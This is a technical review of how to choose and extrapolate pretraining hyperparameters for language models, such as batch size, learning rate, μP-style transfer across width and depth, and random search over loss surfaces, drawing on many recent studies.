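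Kaplan and colleagues expressed the critical batch size as a function of the loss. Bergsma and colleagues found, as Zhang and colleagues had earlier, that it depends instead on the amount of data and hardly changes with model size. Zhang and colleagues used a stricter definition, the batch size at which a run needs 20 percent more data than the minimum, and fitted it as 22.91 D^0.47 tokens, where D is the number of training tokens. For 100 billion training tokens, that is about 3.4 million tokens, three times Step Law's best batch size. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) used this formula to set batch sizes for a scaling study, subtracting 20 percent for safety and rounding down to a power of two.

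The critical size also changes during training. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured it directly at several points in a run and concluded that batches should start small and grow. With that schedule, they trained a 1-billion-parameter model to a slightly lower loss than the original run in 43 percent fewer steps. Most grid sweeps keep the batch size constant during each run, so their formulas describe the best constant value. *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (2026) derives the best batch size schedule for a given learning-rate schedule and reports that it consistently beats a constant batch size.

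### A loss law with steps and batch size

McCandlish and colleagues' equation has an awkward consequence. It implies that the smallest possible batch always makes the best use of data, whereas sweeps with AdamW find that the loss gets worse below a certain batch size. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, proposed a formula that has a best batch size. It splits the data term of Hoffmann and colleagues' law in two:

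L(N, M, K) = E + A/N^α + B/M^β + C/K^γ

M is the batch size in tokens, K is the number of steps, and B and C are now fitted constants. For a fixed amount of data D = MK, larger batches reduce the third term but leave fewer steps, which increases the fourth. Replacing K with D/M and setting the derivative with respect to M to zero gives

M* = (βB/(γC))^(1/(β + γ)) D^(γ/(β + γ))

The best batch size is therefore a power law in D and does not depend on N. Schaipp fitted the formula to the Step Law runs, using the best learning rate at each batch size, and obtained M* = 0.667 D^0.566, almost the same as Step Law's 0.58 D^0.571.

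The standard method uses only the best batch size in each sweep, whereas the three-term law is fitted to all of them. To test how much this helps, Schaipp kept two randomly chosen batch sizes for each N and D, or 28 percent of the data points. The three-term law still gave an optimal batch size of 0.84 D^0.555 tokens, while fitting a power law directly to the better of each pair gave 2,853 D^0.210. At 10 trillion training tokens, the three-term law gives about 14 million tokens per batch, close to Step Law's 15 million, and the direct fit gives 1.5 million. Using the three-term law reduces only the number of batch sizes to test, since each remaining point still requires a learning-rate sweep.

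Schaipp also estimated that batch sizes that waste no more than 5 percent of the compute span a factor of about four from smallest to largest. The three-term law did not predict losses accurately enough for this estimate, so Schaipp fitted a separate curve to each combination of N and D.

Schaipp warns against using the three-term law to divide compute between model size and data, even though it can be reliable for batch size. When fitted to the Step Law runs, the law gives an irreducible loss of almost zero, which cannot be right for natural language. Its exponents imply that the best model size grows with compute as C^0.37, while Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, fitted to the best runs in the same collection, implies C^0.67. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, the recommended model sizes diverge by a factor of nearly eight.

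### Where the straight line bends

All these extrapolations assume a power law, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the line stays straight in *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training*, using models of 22 to 707 million parameters trained on 5 to 100 billion tokens. They held the batch size at about half a million tokens and tried learning rates a factor of two apart. The best rate fell as models and data grew, but more slowly at larger scales, so a line through the small runs predicted too low a rate for the large ones.

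Yang and colleagues traced the bend to the size of the weights. Modern networks contain normalisation layers, which make the output of most weight matrices depend on the direction of the weights and not on their size. Learning therefore depends on how far each step turns the weights. They call this the effective learning rate and define it as the distance between successive weight vectors, each scaled to length one.

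Under AdamW, updates tend to enlarge the weights and weight decay shrinks them, until the two effects balance after roughly 1/(2ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. The effective learning rate is proportional to η before that point and to √η afterwards. With λ at 0.1, reaching balance takes about 5,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001. At 0.000015 it takes over 300,000, but the longest runs lasted only 200,000.

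Suppose the best effective rate falls as D^−a. The best η then falls as D^−2a for short runs with high learning rates, where the weights have time to balance, but only as D^−a for long runs with very low rates, where they don't have time. On logarithmic axes, the slope of the best η against D therefore halves as runs get longer, even though the best effective rate follows a straight line throughout.

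Yang and colleagues measured how much extra compute ignoring the bend would require for their largest model, trained on 100 billion tokens. They first extrapolated from shorter runs of the same model that together used 13 percent of the target compute. The ordinary learning rate they predicted was so low that the model would have needed 17 percent more compute to reach the best loss. Extrapolating the effective rate instead reduced the extra compute to 1.2 percent. When the shorter runs used 38 percent of the target compute, the extra compute was 1.2 percent with the ordinary rate and 0.7 percent with the effective rate. The bend therefore matters most in long extrapolations, where developers most need a formula.

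It is unclear how far the result applies to Step Law, in which the batch size grows and the learning rate stays much higher. In Bjorck and colleagues' test with a 50-million-parameter model, the predicted learning rates were somewhat too high at 200 and 400 billion tokens and too low only at 800 billion.

### Fewer runs for the same law

Many runs in a grid sweep use settings that turn out to be poor. *Efficiently Estimating Optimal Hyperparameter Scaling Laws through Power-Law Entropy Search* (Chen, Ament and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that chooses each run by how much it should reveal about the scaling law. The method, Power-Law Entropy Search, is a form of Bayesian optimisation with a surrogate that predicts the loss for any model size, amount of data and hyperparameter value.

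The program draws many plausible loss surfaces from the surrogate and finds the best setting on each of them at a range of scales. Where the surfaces agree, the best setting is fairly certain. The program fits a power law to these estimates, giving more weight to the certain ones, and calculates a covariance matrix Σ that describes the remaining uncertainty in the law's constants. It then scores each possible next run by

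(log det Σ − log det Σ′)/(ND)^d

where Σ′ is the covariance matrix the program expects after that run. The numerator measures the information gained, and the denominator penalises expensive runs, more heavily for larger values of d. Most of the runs the program chose took less than 6 percent of the compute of one run at the target size.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on an artificial loss function, on a surrogate built from the Step Law runs, and on real training runs of Llama-style models with 9.4 to 600 million parameters. The method found accurate laws with less than a tenth of the compute that grid search and two other methods needed. The real runs tuned only the learning rate, always with 20 tokens per parameter. In the surrogate test, the method targeted only the law for learning rate, but its choices also recovered the law for batch size.

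The covariance matrix also provides a stopping rule, which ends the search once the uncertainty in the predicted setting at the target size is low enough. Both the prediction and its uncertainty assume a power law, so if the true trend bends, as it does in Yang and colleagues' experiments, the search could stop early with a precise but wrong answer.

Chen and colleagues found that spreading grid search runs evenly across model scales gave better predictions than spending the whole budget on very small models, although each optimum was less precise. Hundreds of runs on very small models can pin down the best setting at that scale, but points crowded together at one end determine the slope of a fitted line poorly. Even a small error in the slope leads to a larger prediction error the further the line is extended.

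### The settings outside the grid

A sweep of learning rate and batch size holds the other hyperparameters fixed. For Step Law, Li and colleagues fixed weight decay at 0.1, Adam's β₁ and β₂ at 0.9 and 0.95, and warmup at 2,000 steps. The pair with the lowest loss is the best for those values, but it may differ noticeably from the pair that would be best if all the settings were tuned together.

The fixed warmup of 2,000 steps is a particular concern at small scale. With 2 billion training tokens and batches of about 1 million tokens, a run lasts about 1,900 steps and ends before the warmup does. This puts large batches at a disadvantage when data is scarce, but hardly matters at 100 billion tokens. The fixed warmup could therefore make the best batch size appear to grow faster with data than it does. Ajroldi and colleagues also used 2,000 warmup steps, but excluded runs in which warmup would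 have taken more than 30 percent of training. Their exponent for data was 0.46, compared with Step Law's 0.571, although the two studies' training recipes also differed in other ways.

Fixed weight decay can distort the comparison in the other direction by making small batches look worse than they are. Bergsma and colleagues trained a model with 610 million parameters at several batch sizes. With a weight decay of 0.1, the loss was 2.595 for batches of 63 sequences and 2.563 for batches of 252. Tuning the weight decay for each batch size halved the gap, from 0.032 to 0.016.

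Batch size may matter very little if the learning rate is adjusted to match it. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) describes a sweep at 10.4 billion tokens in which the best learning rate grew as the 0.56th power of the batch size. With the learning rate tuned for each batch size, the best losses for batches from 256,000 to 1 million tokens were within 0.001 of each other. When losses differ this little, small changes elsewhere in the training recipe can greatly change which combination of batch size and learning rate is best.

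How researchers measure the loss also affects the result. Ajroldi and colleagues found that the best learning rate was up to four times as high when they measured the loss after the final decay as when they measured it before, so a sweep that skips the decay to save compute can lead to a rate that is far too low. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a large production model, found that its fitted law depended strongly on the validation data used.

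Adding just eight values of weight decay to the Step Law sweep would turn 3,700 runs into nearly 30,000.

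## Theory for carrying settings from small models to large ones

Hyperparameter transfer makes it practical to tune many settings at once, because the search uses only small models. But copying the settings unchanged to a large model often fails. One theoretical approach is to change the network's set-up so that the best values stay the same as it grows. Another is to calculate how much the best values change.

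### Why the best learning rate moves with width

Each output of a hidden layer of width n is the sum of n inputs, each multiplied by a weight. The starting weights are random, so positive and negative terms largely cancel and the sum grows only as √n. The standard set-up gives the starting weights a variance of 1/n, which keeps the outputs the same size at every width.

Training updates move the weights in directions related to the inputs, so the n changes tend to add up rather than cancel, and their sum grows in proportion to n. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, whatever the width, so doubling the width doubles the change in the outputs.

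As width changes, no single learning rate suits both the embedding table and the layers that sum over the width. If the learning rate is 0.001, the inputs have size 1 and the changes line up perfectly, one step changes each output of a summing layer by about 1.0 at width 1,024 and by about 2.0 at width 2,048. Halving the learning rate brings the change back to about 1.0, but it also slows the embedding table. Looking up a token reads one row of that table without summing over the width, so each number in the row moves by 0.0005 instead of 0.001.

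Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, solved this with the maximal update parametrisation, or μP. A parameterisation is a set of rules for how starting weights and learning rates depend on a network's size. Under μP each type of layer has its own rule, chosen so that its outputs change by about the same amount per step at every width. With Adam, doubling the width has these effects:

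| Part of the network | Variance of starting weights | Learning rate, standard | Learning rate, μP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings and biases | Same | Same | Same |
| Hidden layers | Half | Same | Half |
| Output layer | A quarter (standard: half) | Same | Half |

In the example, the embeddings keep their learning rate of 0.001, while the hidden and output layers get 0.0005. μP also divides attention scores by the head size d (the length of the vectors that attention compares) instead of √d, because those vectors become correlated during training.

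In a small image classifier, the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192 with the standard set-up, but stayed nearly constant under μP.

### The test on GPT-3

In their largest test of μTransfer, Yang, Hu and colleagues took a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and shrank its width from 4,096 to 256, which left about 40 million parameters. They ran a random search on the small model over six settings, including the learning rate and the scale of the starting weights, using 7 percent of the compute of one full training run. With the copied settings, the large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a model trained with the original GPT-3 settings. Its benchmark results were comparable to those of the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3.

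Some of the gain may not come from tuning, because the two models also differed in other ways. The retrained baseline mistakenly used an older method of representing token positions. The model with copied settings diverged so often that the team trained it with 32-bit numbers, while the baseline used 16-bit numbers.

A smaller test on German-to-English translation is cleaner, because it gives direct tuning and μTransfer the same compute and repeats every search 25 times. That compute was enough to try 5 combinations of settings on the full model or 64 on a model a quarter as wide. The median score was 35.00 with direct tuning and 35.33 with μTransfer (higher is better). Without μP, the copied settings made training diverge.

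μTransfer does not work well for dropout and other settings that mainly control regularisation. How much regularisation a model needs depends on the amount of data as well as on the model's size, and μP's rules take no account of data. The small model also needs a minimum size, which Yang, Hu and colleagues put at roughly width 256, 4 layers and 5,000 training steps.

Copying settings from a small model is useful only if the small model is wide enough to share the large model's best settings, yet narrow enough that its loss is still clearly worse, since otherwise the large model would be unnecessary. It is not obvious why both conditions should hold at once. Ghosh and colleagues call transfer "fast" if the loss added by copied settings shrinks more quickly with width than the remaining gap in performance. They prove that transfer saves compute over direct tuning in the long run if and only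 if it is fast. They conjecture that one component of training is nearly the same at every width and determines the best settings, while another improves with width but hardly affects them. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2025) formally defines transfer as requiring the best learning rate to converge to a constant above zero as width grows. Earlier arguments that this happens in multi-layer networks were heuristic.

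### Which part of μP matters

The derivation of μP assumes that the number of training steps stays fixed while width grows without limit, that updates line up fully with a layer's inputs, and that the dataset does not grow. Large training runs break all three assumptions. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, investigated why μP works anyway. They write ν for the base-2 logarithm of the learning rate and model the loss at width n as

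L(ν, n) = L∞ + A/n^α + ½Cn^γ(ν − ν∞ − B/n^β)²

The first two terms give the best loss at each width. The last is the penalty for missing the best learning rate, which drifts toward a final value as width grows. They use the fitted formula to measure transfer in three ways:

- the fit error, which is the mean squared difference between measured and predicted losses
- the robustness exponent, κ = α − 2β + γ, which should be negative
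- the loss penalty, which is the gap between L∞ and the lowest L∞ of any parameterisation tested

An error in ν as large as the remaining drift, B/n^β, adds ½CB²n^(γ − 2β) to the loss. The ratio of this added loss to A/n^α, the loss that more width could still remove, is proportional to n^κ, where κ = α + γ − 2β. If κ is negative, the ratio shrinks as width grows. But for an error of fixed size, such as the spacing between learning rates in a grid, the ratio is proportional to n^(α + γ), so a negative κ does not make a coarse search safe.

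Kalra and Barkeshli trained transformers with widths n from 128 to 2,048 for 10,000 steps each. Their standard set-up used one learning rate for all layers, proportional to 1/n. It came close to μP on robustness and loss penalty, but unstable training made its fit error about three times μP's.

The two parameterisations differ in four rules: the learning rates of the embeddings and of the normalisation layers, the starting variance of the output layer, and the scaling of attention scores. Testing all 16 combinations showed that the embedding rule mattered most. Adding it to the standard set-up was enough to match μP on all three measures, and removing it from μP brought the instability back. As width grows from 128 to 2,048, the standard set-up cuts the embedding learning rate by a factor of 16, while μP leaves it unchanged.

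Surprisingly, a layer that learns too slowly can make training unstable. Timing also mattered. Slowing the embeddings early in a μP run raised the final loss by 0.1 to 0.2, so later layers did not make up for the poor start.

Changing only the attention scaling, in either parameterisation, made κ large and positive. This result is hard to interpret because every model had a head size of 64, so the change multiplied or divided attention scores by the same factor of 8 at every width. Each configuration was run with only one random seed, so the estimates of κ may be fragile.

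Researchers also disagree about weight decay. In the usual version of AdamW, the strength of weight decay is proportional to the learning rate, η, so when μP lowers a layer's learning rate, it also weakens the decay. Kosson and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, report that μP needs a decay that does not depend on η to transfer learning rates well, and they call this a central mechanism of transfer in practice. Kalra and Barkeshli, however, got reliable transfer with their most stable parameterisations without using weight decay. When they trained every model on 20 tokens per parameter, more weight decay raised κ from negative values to about zero. They leave open what the right rule is for that case.

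### Depth

Each block of a transformer adds its output to a running signal, h. A deeper network adds more outputs, so developers scale each one down by a power of the number of layers, L:

h_(ℓ+1) = h_ℓ + L^(−α) F_ℓ(h_ℓ)

F_ℓ is the function that the block computes, and α is now a chosen constant between ½ and 1. With AdamW, the blocks' learning rate must be proportional to L^(α − 1), where L is the depth. If α is ½, doubling the depth divides both the blocks' outputs and their learning rate by 1.41. If α is 1, doubling the depth halves the outputs and doesn't change the learning rate.

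*Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) recommends α = 1 and calls the resulting parameterisation CompleteP. In tests with 2 to 128 layers, it was the only option that kept the best learning rate and the best scale of starting weights stable. The paper explains this using a block that multiplies two weight matrices together. When both matrices are updated, the change in output includes terms that contain only one of the updates and a term that contains their product. The size of the product term relative to the others scales with depth L as L^(α − 1). With α = ½, going from 2 to 128 layers makes the product term eight times smaller relative to the others, so the deep network learns more linearly than the shallow one that the developer tuned. With α = 1, this ratio is the same at every depth.

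For models with 1.5 billion parameters outside the embeddings, CompleteP needed 11.8 percent less compute than μP with 32 layers and 34.4 percent less with 179. Under μP, settings copied from smaller models work poorly in very deep networks, which makes depth look like a poor choice. CompleteP came within 1 percent of the lowest loss with a network whose width was only 11.8 times its depth, while μP needed a ratio of at least 38.7. Past comparisons of deep and shallow networks may therefore have partly reflected differences in how well the networks were tuned.

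In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration*, Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025) disagree with Dey and colleagues about α. In their own experiments, settings transferred across depth with both α = ½ and α = 1, and ½ gave a slightly lower loss for the largest model. They point out that Dey and colleagues' published code did not follow their own rule for the small constant in Adam's denominator, but they do not establish that this caused the difference in results.

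### Batch size, duration and separate settings for each module

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also give rules for batch size and training length. They treat training as a random path in which each step adds noise whose variance is proportional to η², the square of the learning rate. Over K steps, the total variance is proportional to Kη², and runs with the same total should behave alike. Quadrupling the batch size while keeping the data fixed leaves a quarter as many steps, so the learning rate has to double to keep the total the same.

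One set of scaling rules makes the learning rate and weight decay proportional to √(B/D), where B is the batch size and D is the amount of training data, and makes 1 − β₁ and 1 − β₂ proportional to B/D. If a developer quadruples the data at a fixed batch size, the learning rate and weight decay halve, and a β₁ of 0.9 becomes 0.975.

The batch-size rule follows from the theory as long as the steps are small. The duration rule is a hypothesis that matched the measured optima in experiments that all used a cosine schedule. A separate test compared 4,842 learning-rate schedules at five training lengths. The best schedule for a short run was never the first part of the best schedule for a longer run.

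Rules for so many dimensions make a much larger search on the small model practical. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tuned settings separately for 13 types of module, such as the embeddings and the attention weights, in a model with 50 million parameters. A model with the best shared settings needed 2.3 times as much training to reach the same loss. To limit the search, they gave each module type one multiplier and each layer another, and multiplied the two. Tuning every layer's learning rate without this restriction brought almost no further improvement.

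They then copied the settings to a run with about 600 times the compute, where the advantage fell from 2.3 times to 1.32 times. They do not know whether the copied settings had become less suitable or separate settings matter less in large models.

### Fixing the size of the weights

Muon, an alternative to Adam, reshapes the update to each weight matrix so that it acts about equally strongly in all directions. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) describes Hyperball, which can be combined with Muon and keeps each matrix at a fixed Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Each step has a length of the learning rate η times that norm, and the method then rescales the matrix to its original norm. The learning rate therefore roughly controls how far each step turns the weights, the quantity that Yang, Zhang and colleagues found easier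 to extrapolate under AdamW.

In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization*, Ren, Liu and colleagues start with fixed-norm Muon, which rescales weight matrices to a fixed norm. They add rules for carrying settings from small models to large ones and call the result HyperP. Weight decay is unnecessary because it mainly shrinks a matrix, and the rescaling reverses that. With 208 million parameters, fixed-norm Muon reached a loss of 2.475 without weight decay, while ordinary Muon reached 2.479 after a search over 25 pairs of learning rate and weight decay.

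The learning rate needs no further adjustment when width changes, but it does when depth changes. Without a depth rule, the best learning rate fell from 0.016 with 8 layers to 0.008 with 24. With the rule, it stayed between 0.014 and 0.016.

Ren and colleagues had no theory for how the best learning rate changes with training length, so they fitted a power law to runs of 10 to 166 billion tokens. The best learning rate fell as D^−0.32, the same exponent that Bjorck and colleagues had found with AdamW. Ren and colleagues suggest that the exponent may be universal, although Ajroldi and colleagues measured about −0.25.

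At 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, an ordinary Muon baseline would have needed 1.58 times as much compute to match HyperP's loss. Fixed-norm Muon without HyperP's rules did worse than the baseline, which could have matched its loss with only 0.70 times the compute. The team tuned each method only once, at the smallest size, so the comparison tests the transfer rules as much as the optimiser. The baseline's rules did not lower the learning rate for longer training. If the exponent of −0.32 also applies to the baseline, its learning rate was about 2.5 times too high at the largest size, which could explain part of HyperP's advantage.

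### Power laws from convergence bounds

Shulgin and colleagues start from a theorem that limits how large the gradient can still be after K steps. They look for the settings that make this upper bound as low as possible. The theorem covers Muon and a simplified version of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient. With momentum fixed (the weight given to past gradients, like Adam's β₁) and K large, the bound is roughly

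C₁/(ηK) + C₂/√b + C₃η

where b is the batch size. The first term reflects the distance still to cover, and it shrinks with more or longer steps. The second is noise in the gradient, which shrinks with larger batches. The third is the error from taking long steps on a curved surface.

For a fixed amount of data D = bK, the first term becomes C₁b/(ηD). Setting the derivative with respect to η to zero gives

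η* = √(C₁b/(C₃D))

Substituting this back gives 2√(C₁C₃b/D) + C₂/√b. The first term rises with b and the second falls, and their sum is smallest when b is proportional to √D, which makes the learning rate proportional to D^(−1/4). With 16 times as much data, the batch size should be four times as large and the learning rate half as high. If the batch size stays fixed, the learning rate should fall to a quarter of its original value.

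The formula reproduces the square-root rule for batch size, whose exponent of 0.5 is close to the 0.56 that Ren and colleagues measured. It also gives a lower learning rate for longer training at a fixed batch size, but its exponent of −0.5 is steeper than the −0.32 and −0.25 from the large sweeps.

The agreement is weaker when batch size and learning rate both vary. Shulgin and colleagues compare their result with the laws from DeepSeek and Step Law, and with two others that von Rütte and colleagues and Filatov and colleagues measured with different optimisers. The comparison with DeepSeek is loose because its exponents are for compute and the others are for data.

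| Source | Exponent for batch size | Exponent for learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bound, with fixed momentum | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| DeepSeek | 0.33 | −0.13 |
| Filatov and colleagues | 0.45 | −0.28 |
| Step Law | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| von Rütte and colleagues | 0.82 | 0.28 |

In the last two laws, the learning rate rises with data. In the simplified bound, the best rate depends only on the number of steps, so it can rise with data only if the batch size grows fast enough to reduce the number of steps. With Step Law's batch sizes, the bound gives a data exponent of −0.21 for the learning rate, compared with Step Law's 0.31. Shulgin and colleagues leave open whether the mismatch comes from how researchers ran the sweeps, the theory's assumptions or the looseness of the bound.

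Tuning momentum as well produces many nearly equal options. With 64 times as much data and an original momentum of 0.9, the theory gives these choices:

| What the developer adjusts | Batch size | Learning rate | Momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate and batch size | 8 times as large | Divided by 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Learning rate and momentum | Same | Divided by 22.6 | 0.9875 |
| All three | Twice as large | Divided by 11.3 | 0.975 |

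In all three cases the bound falls as D^(−1/4). The batch size can grow as fast as √D without changing this rate, as long as the learning rate and momentum change to match. If the batch size is free to grow, retuning momentum improves the bound by a factor of at most 1.19. If hardware limits the batch size, momentum has to rise with the amount of data, or noise stops the bound from falling. If real training has a similarly flat minimum, it will be hard to identify one best exponent for batch size from a sweep that also tunes momentum.

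### What theory leaves to measurement

These theories mainly cover optimisation settings such as the learning rate, momentum, the starting weights and, with less certainty, batch size and weight decay. They do not give values for dropout or the data mix, and most rules assume a fixed type of architecture. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) notes that μP's rules for mixture-of-experts models assume a fixed number of experts and fixed routing, although experiments suggest that settings can transfer more widely. Shulgin and colleagues' analysis holds model size fixed and leaves out weight decay and learning-rate schedules.

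Even for the settings it covers, theory supplies only ratios, so the starting values have to come from a search on a small model. The constants C₁ and C₃ in the convergence bound are unknown, but they cancel when a developer compares the best learning rates for two amounts of data. The bound can therefore predict how the best rate changes with the amount of data, but not the penalty for missing it. For example, a rate twice the best one adds ½√(C₁C₃b/D) to the bound, which nobody can evaluate without measuring the constants.

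The infinite-width argument for μP has the same limitation. It implies that the loss surfaces of wide networks become alike, but it doesn't give a value for their curvature. Kalra and Barkeshli had to fit C and γ to their runs. Researchers likewise need experiments to determine whether loss surfaces flatten in larger models, as random searches suggest.

The surface can also have cliffs, where training breaks down. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues tuned modules separately, the learning rates at which this happened differed between modules by up to several orders of magnitude and depended on one another in complicated ways. Unless they set the ranges for random search carefully by hand, either every run failed or the ranges excluded the best settings. They had to search in small steps around settings that already worked.

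## Random search over the whole set of hyperparameters

Besides finding good settings, a random search can measure the loss surface. Its draws are independent, so the share that finish below a given loss estimates how much of the search space is at least that good. Lourie and colleagues used this in 2025 to work out the shape of the surface near its lowest point, and in 2026 they measured how that shape changes as language models grow.

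### The chance of a good draw

Let a be the lowest expected loss that any configuration (one full set of hyperparameter values) can reach. The loss surface has no slope at this minimum, so the loss nearby rises with the square of the distance from it. If only one setting matters and the loss is a + x², where x is the offset from the best value, the draws within ε of the lowest loss are those with x between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2√ε. If two settings matter equally, these draws fill a disc of radius √ε and area πε. In general, they fill an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to ε^(γ/2), where γ is the effective number of hyperparameters, meaning the number of directions in which the loss curves upward.

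If the draws fall evenly over this small region, the chance of landing in it is proportional to its volume. Write b for the loss above which the quadratic shape no longer holds. Among draws that score better than b, the chance of scoring y or lower is

P(Y ≤ y) = ((y − a)/(b − a))^(γ/2)

Lourie and colleagues call this the quadratic distribution. The directions counted in γ can be combinations of settings. If the loss depended only on the ratio of learning rate to batch size, γ would be 1 even though the developer chooses two values. An earlier version of the idea is "low effective dimensionality", which *Finding One's Bearings in the Hyperparameter Landscape* (2024) connects with Bergstra and Bengio's work on random search.

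Suppose a developer wants a 95 percent chance of at least one draw in the lowest 1 percent of the range from a to b. A single draw lands there with probability 0.01^(γ/2), which gives:

| Effective number of hyperparameters, γ | Chance per draw | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 29 |
| 2 | 1% | 299 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 4 | 0.01% | About 30,000 |

These counts include only draws that score better than b. If 44 percent of all draws score better than b, the search needs 67 draws in total when γ is 1 and 680 when γ is 2.

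The same formula gives the speed of the search. After M draws, the average gap between the best loss found and a is close to

(b − a) Γ(1 + 2/γ) M^(−2/γ)

Γ is the gamma function, so the middle factor is 2 when γ = 1 and 1 when γ = 2. Halving the gap takes 1.4 times as many draws if γ = 1, twice as many if γ = 2, and four times as many if γ = 4. In an example from Lourie and colleagues, 100 runs with γ = 2 do as well as about 14 runs with γ = 1 or 858 with γ = 3.

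The formal proof requires a smooth surface with a single lowest point inside the search space and upward curvature in every direction. The last condition failed in all of the 2025 experiments, where γ was smaller than the number of settings. Lourie and colleagues therefore ignore the flat directions and treat the formula's validity as an empirical question. The scale on which the search draws each setting also matters, because the loss has to be roughly quadratic on that scale. They recommend a logarithmic scale for positive settings such as the learning rate, and a logit scale, which spreads out the values close to the limits, for settings with two limits such as Adam's β₁.

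### Adding seed noise

The loss of a real run also depends on its random seed. Lourie and colleagues model this by adding a normally distributed error Z, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, to the quadratic distribution. If F(y) is the formula above, extended to be 0 below a and 1 above b, the chance of scoring y or lower becomes an average over the noise:

P(Y ≤ y) = E[F(y − Z)]

The noisy quadratic distribution has four constants, a, b, γ and σ, which describe the loss surface near its lowest point. Researchers can estimate them by fitting the distribution to the results of a random search. Noise can make a lucky run finish below a, and the fitted a corrects for this. The formula for the speed of the search assumes no noise. Once the remaining gap to a is smaller than σ, extra draws mostly select lucky seeds.

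The fit uses only the runs with the lowest losses. Researchers plot the share of runs below each loss, try several thresholds, and keep the highest one below which the fit still looks good. Lourie and colleagues call the runs below that threshold the asymptotic regime.

### Tests on three kinds of network

For the 2025 tests, Lourie and colleagues trained 1,024 random configurations in each of three settings:

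| Network and task | Hyperparameters searched | Share of draws in the asymptotic regime |
|---|---|---|
| Llama with 33 million parameters, pretraining on web text | 6 | 44% |
| DeBERTaV3, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another | 5 | 57% |
| ResNet18, classifying ImageNet photographs | 8 | 34% |

In all three, the fitted curve stayed inside the 95 percent confidence bands around the measured distribution. These shares are large enough that the median result of a search is in the region near the best settings after one or two draws, so a theory of that region can be useful.

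The region was smaller for some other image classifiers, covering 18 percent of draws for AlexNet (2012) and 20 percent for the newer ConvNeXt Tiny. Even so, the median search reaches it within four draws. With the same search space, the estimate of γ was 2 for all three image classifiers and 1 for both versions of DeBERTa that the team tested. Lourie and colleagues therefore suggest that γ depends more on which settings the search covers than on the network.

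The assumptions about noise were tested on the scores of eight ResNet18 configurations, each retrained 128 times. The scores were close to normally distributed for all but the worst configuration, and σ was about the same for the best six. The region where σ is constant was therefore larger than the region where the quadratic fits. This test covered only the image classifier. For language models, the evidence that the noise is normal with constant σ is indirect and comes from the good fit of the whole curve.

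The last test was a forecast. Without noise, the median best loss after k draws from the region is

a + (b − a)(1 − 2^(−1/k))^(2/γ)

A fit to a short search therefore predicts how a longer one would go. Lourie and colleagues picked 48 of the 1,024 runs in each setting, chose thresholds using only those runs, and compared their forecast with one that assumed no shape for the curve. The central estimates were similar because both methods used the same 48 runs, so both err when those runs are unrepresentative. The uncertainty bands without an assumed shape became uninformative after 8 draws, while those from the noisy quadratic extended beyond 48 and contained the true curve wherever the other method's bands did. But the comparison used only one set of 48 runs per setting, and with 80 percent bands, at least one of three should miss the true curve about half the time.

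### Fractal edges and smooth valleys

Other measurements of hyperparameter surfaces seem to give very different results. In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) repeatedly trained a tiny network with 16 inputs and 16 hidden units, varying the learning rates of its two layers. Each image plotted 4,096 × 4,096 combinations of the two rates (nearly 17 million), coloured by whether training converged or diverged. About 50 images, each at twice the magnification of the one before, showed new detail at every level, over more than ten orders of magnitude.

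A fractal is a set with detail at every scale. The best-known example is the boundary of the Mandelbrot set, which separates values of c for which repeating z → z² + c stays bounded from values for which it grows without limit. Training is similar because it also repeats one operation many times and can diverge. In all six of Sohl-Dickstein's experiments, which included different activation functions, small batches and a search over the starting weights, the boundary between hyperparameters for which training converges and those for which it diverges was fractal. Its fractal dimension ranged from 1.17 to 1.98, where a smooth curve has dimension 1 and a filled area has dimension 2.

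Torkamandi (2025), in *Mapping the Edge of Chaos*, found a similar boundary in a transformer with 95,973 parameters trained on Shakespeare. The study varied two learning rates, one for the attention layers and one for everything else, and measured a boundary dimension between 1.54 and 1.98. It counted a run as converged only if its recent losses were low, steady and clearly below its early ones, so the boundary partly separates good runs from mediocre ones. A dimension near 2 could also come from random speckle. Such a boundary doesn't require a complicated network. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) produced fractal boundaries by adding a cosine ripple to a simple loss function, once the ripple was strong enough to make the loss non-convex.

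The two descriptions are compatible because they apply to different parts of the search space. Sohl-Dickstein saw fractal structure only at the boundary of trainability, while the noisy quadratic describes configurations that train well. Sohl-Dickstein's runs also all used the same starting weights and data, whereas the hyperparameter loss surface is an average over seeds. If each seed has a slightly different boundary, averaging would probably blur the finest detail.

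The boundary could still matter because, as Sohl-Dickstein points out, the best settings are typically near the edge of instability. A random search is poorly suited to measuring how near they are, because with six hyperparameters, 1,024 draws are no denser than a grid with about three values of each. The distribution of scores also does not show where the failed runs were, so a sharp drop in performance on one side of the optimum could go unnoticed.

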